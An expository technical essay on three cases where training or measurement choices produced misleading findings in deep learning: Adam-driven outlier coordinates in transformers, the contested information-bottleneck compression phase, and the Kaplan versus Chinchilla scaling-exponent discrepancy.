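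Superposition can occur even when each neuron has a single role. In a transformer, a neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A layer often has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, for example 16,000 neurons and 4,000 dimensions. The neurons' vectors then can't all be perpendicular, so distinct concepts can overlap in the stream even if every neuron has exactly one role.

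The toy model is more about this kind of shared space than about neurons. Its hidden layer has no activation function, and rotating all the feature directions together leaves every output unchanged, so its individual coordinates have no special meaning. In a real network, the optimizer can still make some coordinates special. To test for superposition in a trained model, researchers must measure whether feature directions overlap and whether each feature can still be recovered. This is easy in the toy model because the researcher chooses the features, but in a trained network they are usually unknown.

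## Outlier coordinates in transformers and the Adam optimizer

In large language models, a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream, which all of a transformer's layers read and write, carry values up to 20 times larger than the others, though in theory no coordinate should have a special role. In experiments, much of this effect came from the Adam optimizer, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, but normalization layers can also produce it.

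The expectation comes from a symmetry. Suppose a layer multiplies the stream h by a weight matrix W, and R is any rotation. If the stream becomes Rh and the weights become WRᵀ, the layer computes the same result:

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

If the residual stream is rotated and every layer's weights are rotated to match, the network computes the same function in different coordinates. If nothing in training singled out particular coordinates, each feature would point in a roughly random direction. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature's component along any one of them would typically be about 1/√1280, or 3%, of the feature's length. A network has a privileged basis if its coordinates do have special significance.

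Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that large transformers differ sharply from this picture. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in only six coordinates. Setting these coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random coordinates.

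### Eliminating the other causes

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them exceeded 6 in size somewhere in a test batch. To avoid depending on that cutoff, the team also measured kurtosis, which shows how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

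kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / [average of (x − mean)²]²

Kurtosis was computed across the coordinates of each token's vector and averaged over many tokens. The neutral value is 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution whatever its variance. A random direction can be drawn by taking every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector, so a feature with a random direction has roughly normal coordinates, and so does a sum of such features.

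Suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one equals 20. The average fourth power is about 128 and the average square about 1.31, so the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The real activations behaved the same way, with a kurtosis far above 3 that fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. (A high value indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features could have normally distributed activations.)

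The team first suspected LayerNorm, the standard normalization step, which subtracts the average coordinate and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale α:

xᵢ ← α xᵢ / √(average of xⱼ²)

Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so this step works the same in any rotated coordinates. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its tails were, if anything, heavier. The outliers therefore did not require LayerNorm.

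Rounding was another possible cause of the outlier coordinates, because a network might preserve small features by keeping large ones in separate coordinates. To test this, the team applied a random rotation to all the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. The test loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it varies between seeds. This ruled out rounding in the trained model's forward pass, but not rounding in the gradients during training.

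They then trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. One used a single shared rotation between the stream and every layer, and the other used an independent rotation for every read and write. Both performed about as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need a privileged basis to train well. The result also counts against rounding as the explanation, since mixing the coordinates should have hurt performance if rounding had made their separation useful.

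The shared-rotation model still had outliers, however. Its residual stream looked normal, but the vectors that the layers received after the rotation had tails about as heavy as the original model's. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mainly in early layers. The outliers thus appear in the coordinates that the layers' weights use, and mostly when all the layers share the same coordinates.

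This suggested that the cause was Adam, which updates the weights coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion only tentatively, because they had reached it by elimination and some unidentified mechanism could also have been involved.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

If a loss equals five times the first of two weights, its gradient is (5, 0). In coordinates rotated by about 37°, the same gradient is (4, 3). The table gives the first update at a learning rate of 0.001.

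| Optimizer | Update in the original coordinates | Update in the rotated coordinates | Rotated update converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.005, 0) | (−0.004, −0.003) | (−0.005, 0) |
| Adam | (−0.001, 0) | (−0.001, −0.001) | (−0.0014, −0.0002) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether or not the coordinates are rotated. Adam's first update moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by the learning rate, so rotating the coordinates changes both the length and the direction of the step. In the rotated coordinates, Adam even moves the second original weight, which has no effect on the loss.

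The difference arises because squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Singh (2026) shows in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Muon, Shampoo, and a version of Adam with one shared estimate of gradient size all avoid the problem. An optimizer with adaptive step sizes therefore depends on the coordinates only if it adapts each coordinate separately.

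Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights in their attention heads. The models in each pair did not diverge under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first update, and the products of their query and key weights ended up 56% apart.

Adam's dependence on coordinates can also be useful. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained much worse after a random rotation of its parameter space. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that performance falls further as the rotation mixes more parameters. The 2023 rotations did no harm, probably because they mixed only the residual stream coordinates.

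None of this explains why a few coordinates become so large. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, offer part of an answer. Let X hold the activations, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Then

sum of squared entries of XᵀX = sum of squared entries of XXᵀ

When the vectors for different tokens point in similar directions, the right side of the identity is large, so the left side must be large too. That requires either a few dominant coordinates or strong correlations between coordinates. Rotating the stream shifts the total between these two forms, so an optimizer that depends on the choice of coordinates could plausibly favor the form with a few dominant coordinates. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar token vectors, whose average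 correlation peaked above 0.8. The team acknowledges that the argument is incomplete, because the identity alone doesn't determine which form the total takes.

### Training with other optimizers

In 2024, two researchers tested the suspicion about Adam. They trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which does not depend on the coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run took about 16 times as many updates to reach the same loss, so too little training can't explain the absence of outliers. The researchers concluded that Adam was the primary cause.

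*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's update, and rotates the result back. This changes Adam's coordinates while keeping its adaptive steps. All the models in the table used single-scale RMSNorm and a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to no tokens.

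| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs were eight times longer than the others. OrthoAdam is better evidence because it removed the outliers with the same number of updates as Adam and nearly the same perplexity.

But OrthoAdam worked only together with the other two changes. Kurtosis was 323 with the ordinary softmax, 188 with LayerNorm, and 381 with an RMSNorm that had a separate scale for each coordinate. The softmax result partly reflects massive activations, which are extreme values on a few tokens, usually including the first. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens but only from 515 to 446 on the first. In a Llama 2-style model of the same size, it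 made almost no difference on any token unless the softmax was changed too.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found a similar limit at a larger scale, training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 361 with Muon throughout the model. It was 1,575 with Adam for the embeddings and Muon for the rest, a common arrangement that trains faster. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave the normalization a single scale and added learned matrices that mix the embedding coordinates. That setup still used Adam for the embeddings, so Adam need not produce outliers if other parts of the setup counteract it.

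These results qualify the claim that Adam is the cause. The 2023 team used a single scale in the normalization and still saw outliers because Adam remained. Park and colleagues removed Adam and still saw them, probably because the per-coordinate scales remained. When either of two choices can produce a behavior, changing one at a time can wrongly suggest that neither is a cause.

He et al. likewise attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and optimizers like Adam. They measured outliers in 125-million-parameter models using a version of kurtosis whose minimum is 1. Replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it updates during training, lowered average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Keeping AdamW but redesigning the layers to work without standard normalization lowered it to 12.0, and making both changes lowered it to 1.2.

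### Whether the outliers have a function

Removing outliers from a trained model damages it badly, but this doesn't show that a model has to develop them. *S2D* (2026) calls their magnitudes "preventable artifacts" of AdamW. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue instead that outliers help the network control the size of its other values. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector. If 1,279 coordinates have a typical size of 1 and another equals 100, the root mean square is about 3, and the ordinary values shrink to about a third. The outlier itself doesn't have to affect the next layer much, because RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. In one model, the scale for the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1.

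The team tested this on models with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged when they capped activations at 100, and a cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and a slightly higher final loss. They then added small learned gates after each normalization in a model with gated attention, which gave it another way to rescale its values. With Adam still as the optimizer, the model's largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and its loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

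This evidence is compatible with the rotation experiments. A large component in any direction raises the root mean square, so rescaling does not require the component to lie along a coordinate axis. Per-coordinate scales can suppress the component afterward only if it does, which may be one reason these scales encourage outliers. The rescaling could therefore be useful even if training concentrates the component in a few coordinates only as a side effect.

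In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and output. Vemula gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate stream for the output, and outliers concentrated on the first token appeared there too. This counts against the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the activations serve a useful function or are an effect of the optimizer, because every model used the same optimizer.

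### An effect of the optimizer in working models

Outlier coordinates depend on how a network is trained, but unlike artifacts that disappear outside small experiments, they also occur in very large models. Qiu and colleagues found persistent outlier coordinates in Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. This observation is sound, but claiming that every transformer needs them would mistake an effect of the training method for a property of the architecture. Pascanu and colleagues give another example of an optimizer affecting the solution. A small network trained with Shampoo represented its data in fewer dimensions than the same network trained with AdamW.

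Outlier coordinates cause practical problems in quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. A simple 8-bit method divides the range between zero and the largest value into 127 steps. If the largest value is 60, each step is about 0.47 and anything smaller than 0.24 rounds to zero, compared with a cutoff of about 0.012 when the largest value is 3. Dettmers and colleagues found that this method raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than a quantized model half its size. Keeping the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and using a finer scale for the rest restored the original 12.45.

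Removing outliers during training also helps with quantization. Kaul and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Adam, and its perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 when its weights were quantized to 4 bits. For a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.6.

Engineers can also use the rotation symmetry after training. QuaRot, a quantization method, rotates a finished model's activations so that large values spread across many coordinates. When Park and colleagues applied simple 4-bit rounding to their Adam-trained model, its perplexity was 14,476, compared with 16.6 when they used QuaRot.

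## The compression phase of information bottleneck theory

The compression phase is a disputed finding that resulted from the choice of activation function and the way researchers measured its output. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that a network first fits its labels and then spends most of training discarding information about its inputs. They thought this compression explained why deep networks generalize. The compression largely disappears when the network uses ReLU neurons, and even in the original network it depends on how researchers divide the activations into bins.

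Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here the entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains once T is known. Suppose X is one of 4,096 equally likely inputs. Identifying it takes 12 yes-or-no questions, so H(X) is 12 bits. If a layer's activations T reveal only which of 64 equal groups the input belongs to, 6 bits of uncertainty remain, and I(X;T) is 12 − 6 = 6 bits. If every input produces different activations, I(X;T) is 12 bits.

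Tishby and two colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good summary. The best summary T of an input X keeps information about the label Y and discards everything else. It minimizes I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight on information about the label.

### The small tanh network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a fully connected network whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Its hidden neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. The inputs were all 4,096 strings of 12 binary digits, each labeled yes or no. The labeling rule depended only on which of 64 groups a string belonged to, so a layer never needed to carry more than 6 of the input's 12 bits of information. They trained the network with mini-batch SGD and cross-entropy loss, without regularization.

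To measure the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby split the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's activation fell in. Two inputs counted as different only if at least one neuron put them in different bins. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random weights and training samples, and averaged the results. The layers gained information about the label over the first few hundred epochs, then lost information about the input over the thousands that followed.

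Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to mini-batch noise. Around epoch 350, the average gradient became smaller than its variation between batches. From then on, they argued, the weights wander almost at random among settings that fit the data, which erases details that the labels don't require. They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning. They also wrote that the two phases seemed to be a general property of SGD training, though this needed checking on larger problems. When they trained on only 5% of the inputs, however, the compression phase also destroyed information about the label, which fit the theory awkwardly.

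### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code, reproduced both phases, and then replaced tanh with ReLU. Since ReLU has no upper limit, they used 100 equal bins up to the largest activation during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST digits, where they used an estimator that assumes added Gaussian noise instead of using bins.

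A single neuron is enough to show why. Let its input x follow a standard normal distribution, and let its output be tanh(wx) for some weight w. Because x fully determines the output, the measured information is just the entropy of the bins,

I = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that land in bin i. The two outermost of the 30 bins begin at ±0.933, which tanh reaches once wx passes ±1.68. The table works this out for four weights. The ReLU column uses bins of the same width, continued upward as far as necessary.

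| Weight w | tanh outputs in the two outermost bins | Information with tanh (bits) | Information with ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At a weight of 1, the tanh outputs spread almost evenly over the bins, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30. At a weight of 100, nearly every output falls in one of the two end bins, so the binned output carries little more than the sign of x, which is one bit. With a ReLU, half of the inputs give zero, and the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows.

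Weights usually start small and grow during training, and a tanh network must leave the nearly linear middle of the tanh curve to learn anything nonlinear. Its measured information therefore tends to rise and then fall, without any process that selects which information to discard.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause, mini-batch noise. They removed it by training on the full batch, and the tanh network still compressed about as much as it had with mini-batches. The drop in the average gradient relative to its variation also occurred in ReLU networks that never compressed.

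The experiments also did not support the link between compression and generalization. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed. In linear networks, the information can be calculated exactly if a fixed amount of noise is assumed. These networks did not compress, whether they generalized well or badly.

Part of the original intuition was correct. In a linear network with 100 inputs, 70 of them irrelevant to the task, the network's information about those 70 rose and then fell. But the fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, and its total information about the input never decreased.

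### A true value that never changes

The bins exist only in the analysis. The network passes each activation on at full precision, and tanh never maps two different numbers to the same output. In exact arithmetic, a layer's activations therefore almost always identify the input, even if the layer has only a few neurons. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that with 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is 12 bits in every tanh layer at every epoch. With continuous inputs it is infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits and the layer preserves them all. Since I(X;T) is constant in the first case and infinite in the second, the paper concludes that "there is nothing here to estimate." ReLU layers can lose information, since ReLU turns every negative number into zero.

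A curve that rises and falls must therefore come from the estimator. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recomputed the curves for the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins, and the curves flattened at the full 12 bits.

In an updated version of their paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) kept the tanh network and its training the same and changed only the bins. They spaced the bin edges evenly over each neuron's input to tanh, which makes the bins on its output much narrower near −1 and 1. Compression disappeared from most layers. Because only the bins changed, this is the clearest evidence in the dispute that the measurement was at fault. The attacks that overstated delayed robustness were a similar measurement problem.

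With binning at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits of mutual information with the input throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output compressed, and only at the very end, when saturated tanh outputs began to round to the same number.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in measured information. In a linear network with one hidden neuron, halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves every output unchanged. But this halves the hidden activation, so a fixed amount of assumed noise hides more of it and the measured information falls. Generalization depends only on the function the network computes, so the measured information can't explain it.

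### What the bins do measure

The binned value is a poor estimate of mutual information, but it does measure how tightly the activations cluster, because it falls when more inputs share the same combination of bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron and trained the network with that noise, so that a layer's information about the input was finite and depended on the weights. A little noise barely affected performance. On MNIST, a network with a noise level of 0.1 averaged 51 validation errors, compared with 50 without noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, information about the input did fall over a long stretch of training, as inputs from the same class gathered into clusters.

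Clustering is therefore a real behavior of that network. It may not help generalization, though, since some of their networks generalized better when training prevented tight clusters.

### Bins that adapt to each layer

The two sides argued in public while the 2018 paper was under review. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing "how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression with ReLU.

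A fair objection to the ReLU bins was that the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so bins wide enough for the largest values can put a whole layer into the lowest bin. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, instead chose new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values.

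With these bins, ReLU networks that differed only in their initial weights behaved differently. Some compressed first and fitted afterward, some only fitted, and in others the information in the hidden layers hardly changed, so a single run could have supported either side. The average over 50 initializations showed no distinct phases. Several other activation functions that don't saturate at both ends, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average, so saturation can't be the only cause.

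Unlike fixed bins, adaptive bins adjust to a neuron's outputs. With 30 of them, the single tanh neuron in the table would register about 4.9 bits at any weight until its outputs began to round to exactly −1 or 1, so saturation in one neuron has no effect on the measurement before then. Yet Chelombiev and colleagues found that tanh compressed more than any other function they tried. This could reflect clustering across the whole layer, but it could also reflect rounding, since they note that saturated activations were often indistinguishable even in float64.

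Adding L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights and is closely related to weight decay, made ReLU networks compress late in training while test accuracy kept improving. Across ReLU runs, accuracy correlated with compression in the final softmax layer but not in the hidden layers.

### Exact measurement in 8-bit networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for an estimator by building the bins into the network. They rounded every activation to one of 256 evenly spaced levels during training and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. This made the information finite and let them compute it exactly by counting. They trained 50 networks of each type on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs.

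The output layer compressed in both tanh and ReLU networks. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones stayed almost constant. In the ReLU networks, no hidden layer compressed. On MNIST, a ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons compressed slightly but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept essentially all the information about the input throughout training.

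"Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks" concluded that the 2017 results of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby "were not artifacts of binning". This is correct for 8-bit networks, which really do lose information. But their levels are evenly spaced, so a saturated tanh neuron's outputs cluster in the end levels just as they do in the end bins. Exact measurements of ordinary 32-bit networks in the same paper showed almost no loss of information between layers. The 2017 network was not an 8-bit network, so the objection that binning created its apparent compression still stands.

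The wider literature is just as divided. Of the studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list from a 2020 review, six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. One of the six that did not observe it was a study of infinitely wide networks by Shwartz-Ziv and another colleague. Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, includes both that study and the 2017 paper.

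As a general stage of training, the compression phase is an artifact in the sense used here. Changing only the activation function removes it from the hidden layers, and changing only the bin spacing removes it from most layers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby presented it, with some caution, as apparently general.

### Late clustering and weight decay

Recent work has shifted attention from the information curve to the clusters themselves. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect late compression to neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of training examples from the same class shrink toward a single point. They rescale the representations so that the longest has length 1, add Gaussian noise with variance σ², and call the result Z. If V is the average variance within a class, then

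I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

The left side is the information about the input that is unrelated to the label, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). As the classes tighten, V falls, which lowers the limit on this information. Because of the rescaling, uniform growth of the activations has no effect, which avoids one problem with fixed bins.

They also derived how long each process takes. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, fitting the training data takes a time proportional to 1/η, while the classes are guaranteed to tighten only after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). With a weight decay of 0.01, the second time is about 100 times longer, ignoring constant factors. This would explain why compression can come so late, and it fits the finding that ReLU networks compressed reliably once they had L2 regularization.

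In one set of experiments, a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST lost surplus information sooner when weight decay was stronger, on average across five seeds. The information estimates are rough. Computing them required first reducing the data to four dimensions, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A second measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend, and the within-class variance, which needs no such estimator, also fell sooner with stronger decay.

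Sakamoto and Sato's account doesn't show that the 2017 theory was right. They attribute the timing to weight decay, which the original network didn't have, and their proof uses full gradients, so mini-batch noise plays no part. The proof also assumes squared error, a smooth activation function and particular initial weights. They did prove that a smaller V lowers an upper bound on test error, but lowering that bound doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

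The main experiments also started with weights eight times their normal size, a method Liu and colleagues had used to make an image classifier grok. The long delay before compression may therefore be caused by that initialization. Repeating the measurements with ordinary initial weights would test this.

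## Scaling exponents fitted to small, untuned models

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs and use to plan a large one. Two famous laws disagree about how large a language model should be for a given amount of compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best number of parameters N grows with compute C as

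N ∝ C^0.73

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found

N ∝ C^0.50

Later work traced the gap mainly to choices in the 2020 study that suited its larger models but not its smaller ones.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget the choice of N also fixes D. With 1,000 times more compute, the 2020 law recommends about 155 times more parameters and 6.5 times more tokens. The 2022 law recommends about 32 times more of each. (Both laws assume that nearly every token is new.)

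At first, developers followed the older advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then spent roughly Gopher's compute on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, though one comparison can't establish an exponent.

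### How a fixed setting changes a slope

A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its exponent is the line's slope. An error that multiplies every estimate of the best model size by the same factor moves the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that is proportionally larger for small models changes the slope.

Suppose the true exponent is 0.50. A badly chosen setting makes the best model look four times too small at the lowest budget, and the error fades evenly to nothing by the time the budget is 1,000 times larger. The fitted exponent is then

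0.50 + log 4 / log 1000 ≈ 0.70

The fit looks fine within the range of the experiments, and its estimate at the top of the range is correct. But extrapolating by another factor of 1,000 gives a model four times too large.

### Correcting the 2020 setup step by step

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate schedule. The 2020 runs used the same long schedule regardless of the number of tokens, so a loss recorded partway through was higher than if the learning rate had already decayed. They showed that this mismatch raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

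In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this and other explanations in more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text. They first imitated the 2020 setup, then corrected it in stages.

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
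|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup also shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning rate decay also matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer tuned to model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured a raw exponent of 0.88. They adjusted it to 0.73 by estimating how much compute each run would have needed with a smaller batch.

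The largest correction concerns the last layer, which produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left vocabulary parameters out of their count of model size because the loss then followed a cleaner trend across networks of different depths. They also left the last layer out of their compute estimate. In the smallest model of Porian and colleagues, with a width of 96 and a vocabulary of 50,432, this layer holds 4.84 million of the 5.17 million parameters they count, so omitting it understates the compute by 94%. In their largest model, the error is 8%.

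Warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, was too long for small models. The 2020 runs spent 3,000 updates on it, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters would finish training after 100 million tokens, about a fifteenth of the way through the warmup. For a model with 900 million parameters, the warmup would take up less than a tenth of training. Small models did well only if they trained past the warmup, so the best choice at low compute budgets appeared to be a tiny model trained on a lot of data. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

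They tested this rule on a model with 108 million parameters. Warmups of a quarter to eight times the model's size gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546. A warmup of sixteen times its size, close to what the 2020 setting works out to for this model, gave a loss of 3.586.

Matching the decay of the learning rate to each run, the remedy that the 2022 explanation implies, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. The final setup reached about 0.50 with a constant learning rate, so decay isn't needed to get the Chinchilla exponent. Yet decay lowered the loss substantially, which means that a setting can matter a lot for performance and hardly at all for the slope. (Warmup is also part of a schedule, so on a generous reading Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right.)

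The last correction covers batch size, learning rate and Adam's β₂. With the fixed 2020 batch of about 524,000 tokens, a model with 5 million parameters would get only about 200 updates from its 100 million tokens. Porian and colleagues used 642 small training runs to find how the best settings change with model size. The best batch grew from 20 sequences for the smallest model to 640 for the largest, while the best learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. Their fixed batch of 256 sequences was right for a model with 220 million parameters but about 13 times too large for the smallest. After tuning, the best ratio of tokens to parameters on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 across the range of compute budgets. Under the 2020 settings and way of counting parameters, it had ranged from 8 to 1,536.

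The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under the Chinchilla law, so the tuned settings could have biased the fit toward that law. The team used losses recorded earlier in those runs to estimate that ideal tuning at every ratio would move the exponent by less than 0.032, which is too little to bring it up to 0.73.

Kaplan and colleagues had considered some of these problems. They warned that they might have failed to tune a setting with an important effect on scaling. They also compared learning rate schedules and judged the choice "mostly irrelevant", but the comparison they plotted used a single model with 3 million parameters, so it couldn't reveal an error that varies with model size.

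### Parameter counting on its own

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler explanation with very little model training. They used the Chinchilla study's loss formula to calculate the exponent its researchers would have found if they had ignored vocabulary parameters and used models as small as those of 2020.

Their calculation needs a rule connecting the two ways of counting. If N now stands for the parameters outside the vocabulary layers, the total is approximately

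N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where ω is about 47,500 for the Chinchilla models. The cube root appears because vocabulary parameters grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest grow as the width cubed if depth increases along with width. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each.

The bias is easiest to see in a model so small that nearly all its parameters belong to the vocabulary. Its total size is then proportional to its width d. If tokens should grow in step with total size, D is proportional to d as well. A researcher who counts only the other parameters sees a model size proportional to d³ and a compute proportional to d³ × d = d⁴, and so concludes that

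N ∝ C^(3/4)

Fits to small models have given an exponent of 0.75 when the true value was 0.50. For larger models, the relation isn't a power law. In Pearce and Song's formula, the local slope rises to nearly 1 at around 2 million non-vocabulary parameters, then falls back toward 0.5. When they simulated 20 models, ranging from 790 non-vocabulary parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single line, they got a slope of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used for the loss formula.

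They also trained five tiny models, each with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. Using one learning rate for every size, instead of the best rate for each, raised the 0.49 to 0.58.

The same approach explains why the two studies disagree about how fast loss falls with compute. In the 2020 study, loss fell as C^−0.057. The Chinchilla formula includes a minimum loss that no model can beat, and the part of the loss above that minimum falls as roughly C^−0.16 to C^−0.18. Simulating the 2020 study's counting method, model sizes and formula, which has no minimum, gave exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, much closer to the 2020 result.

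### Where the two explanations part

Both teams found that how parameters are counted matters most, that an untuned learning rate also raises the exponent, and that decaying the learning rate has little effect. They disagree about how much of the discrepancy remains once the count is corrected. Pearce and Song can move the exponent from 0.50 to 0.73 by changing the count alone, while Porian and colleagues still had an exponent of 0.70 after correcting it.

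The accounts differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, which already allows for the oversized batch, whereas the table starts from the raw exponent. Porian and colleagues also ran tuned models with the old count and the long warmup, and got 0.717 on RefinedWeb. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.12 when applied first and by about 0.11 when applied after the other two corrections, so its contribution doesn't depend much on the order. The remaining 0.22 comes from counting and warmup together, and here the accounts do conflict, because in the simulation all of it comes from counting.

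The larger experiments deserve more weight on this point. They used about as much compute as the 2020 study and about 1,000 times as much as Pearce and Song, who did not test the length of the warmup. Their models also grew large enough for the vocabulary layer to shrink from nearly all of the model to a small share of it.

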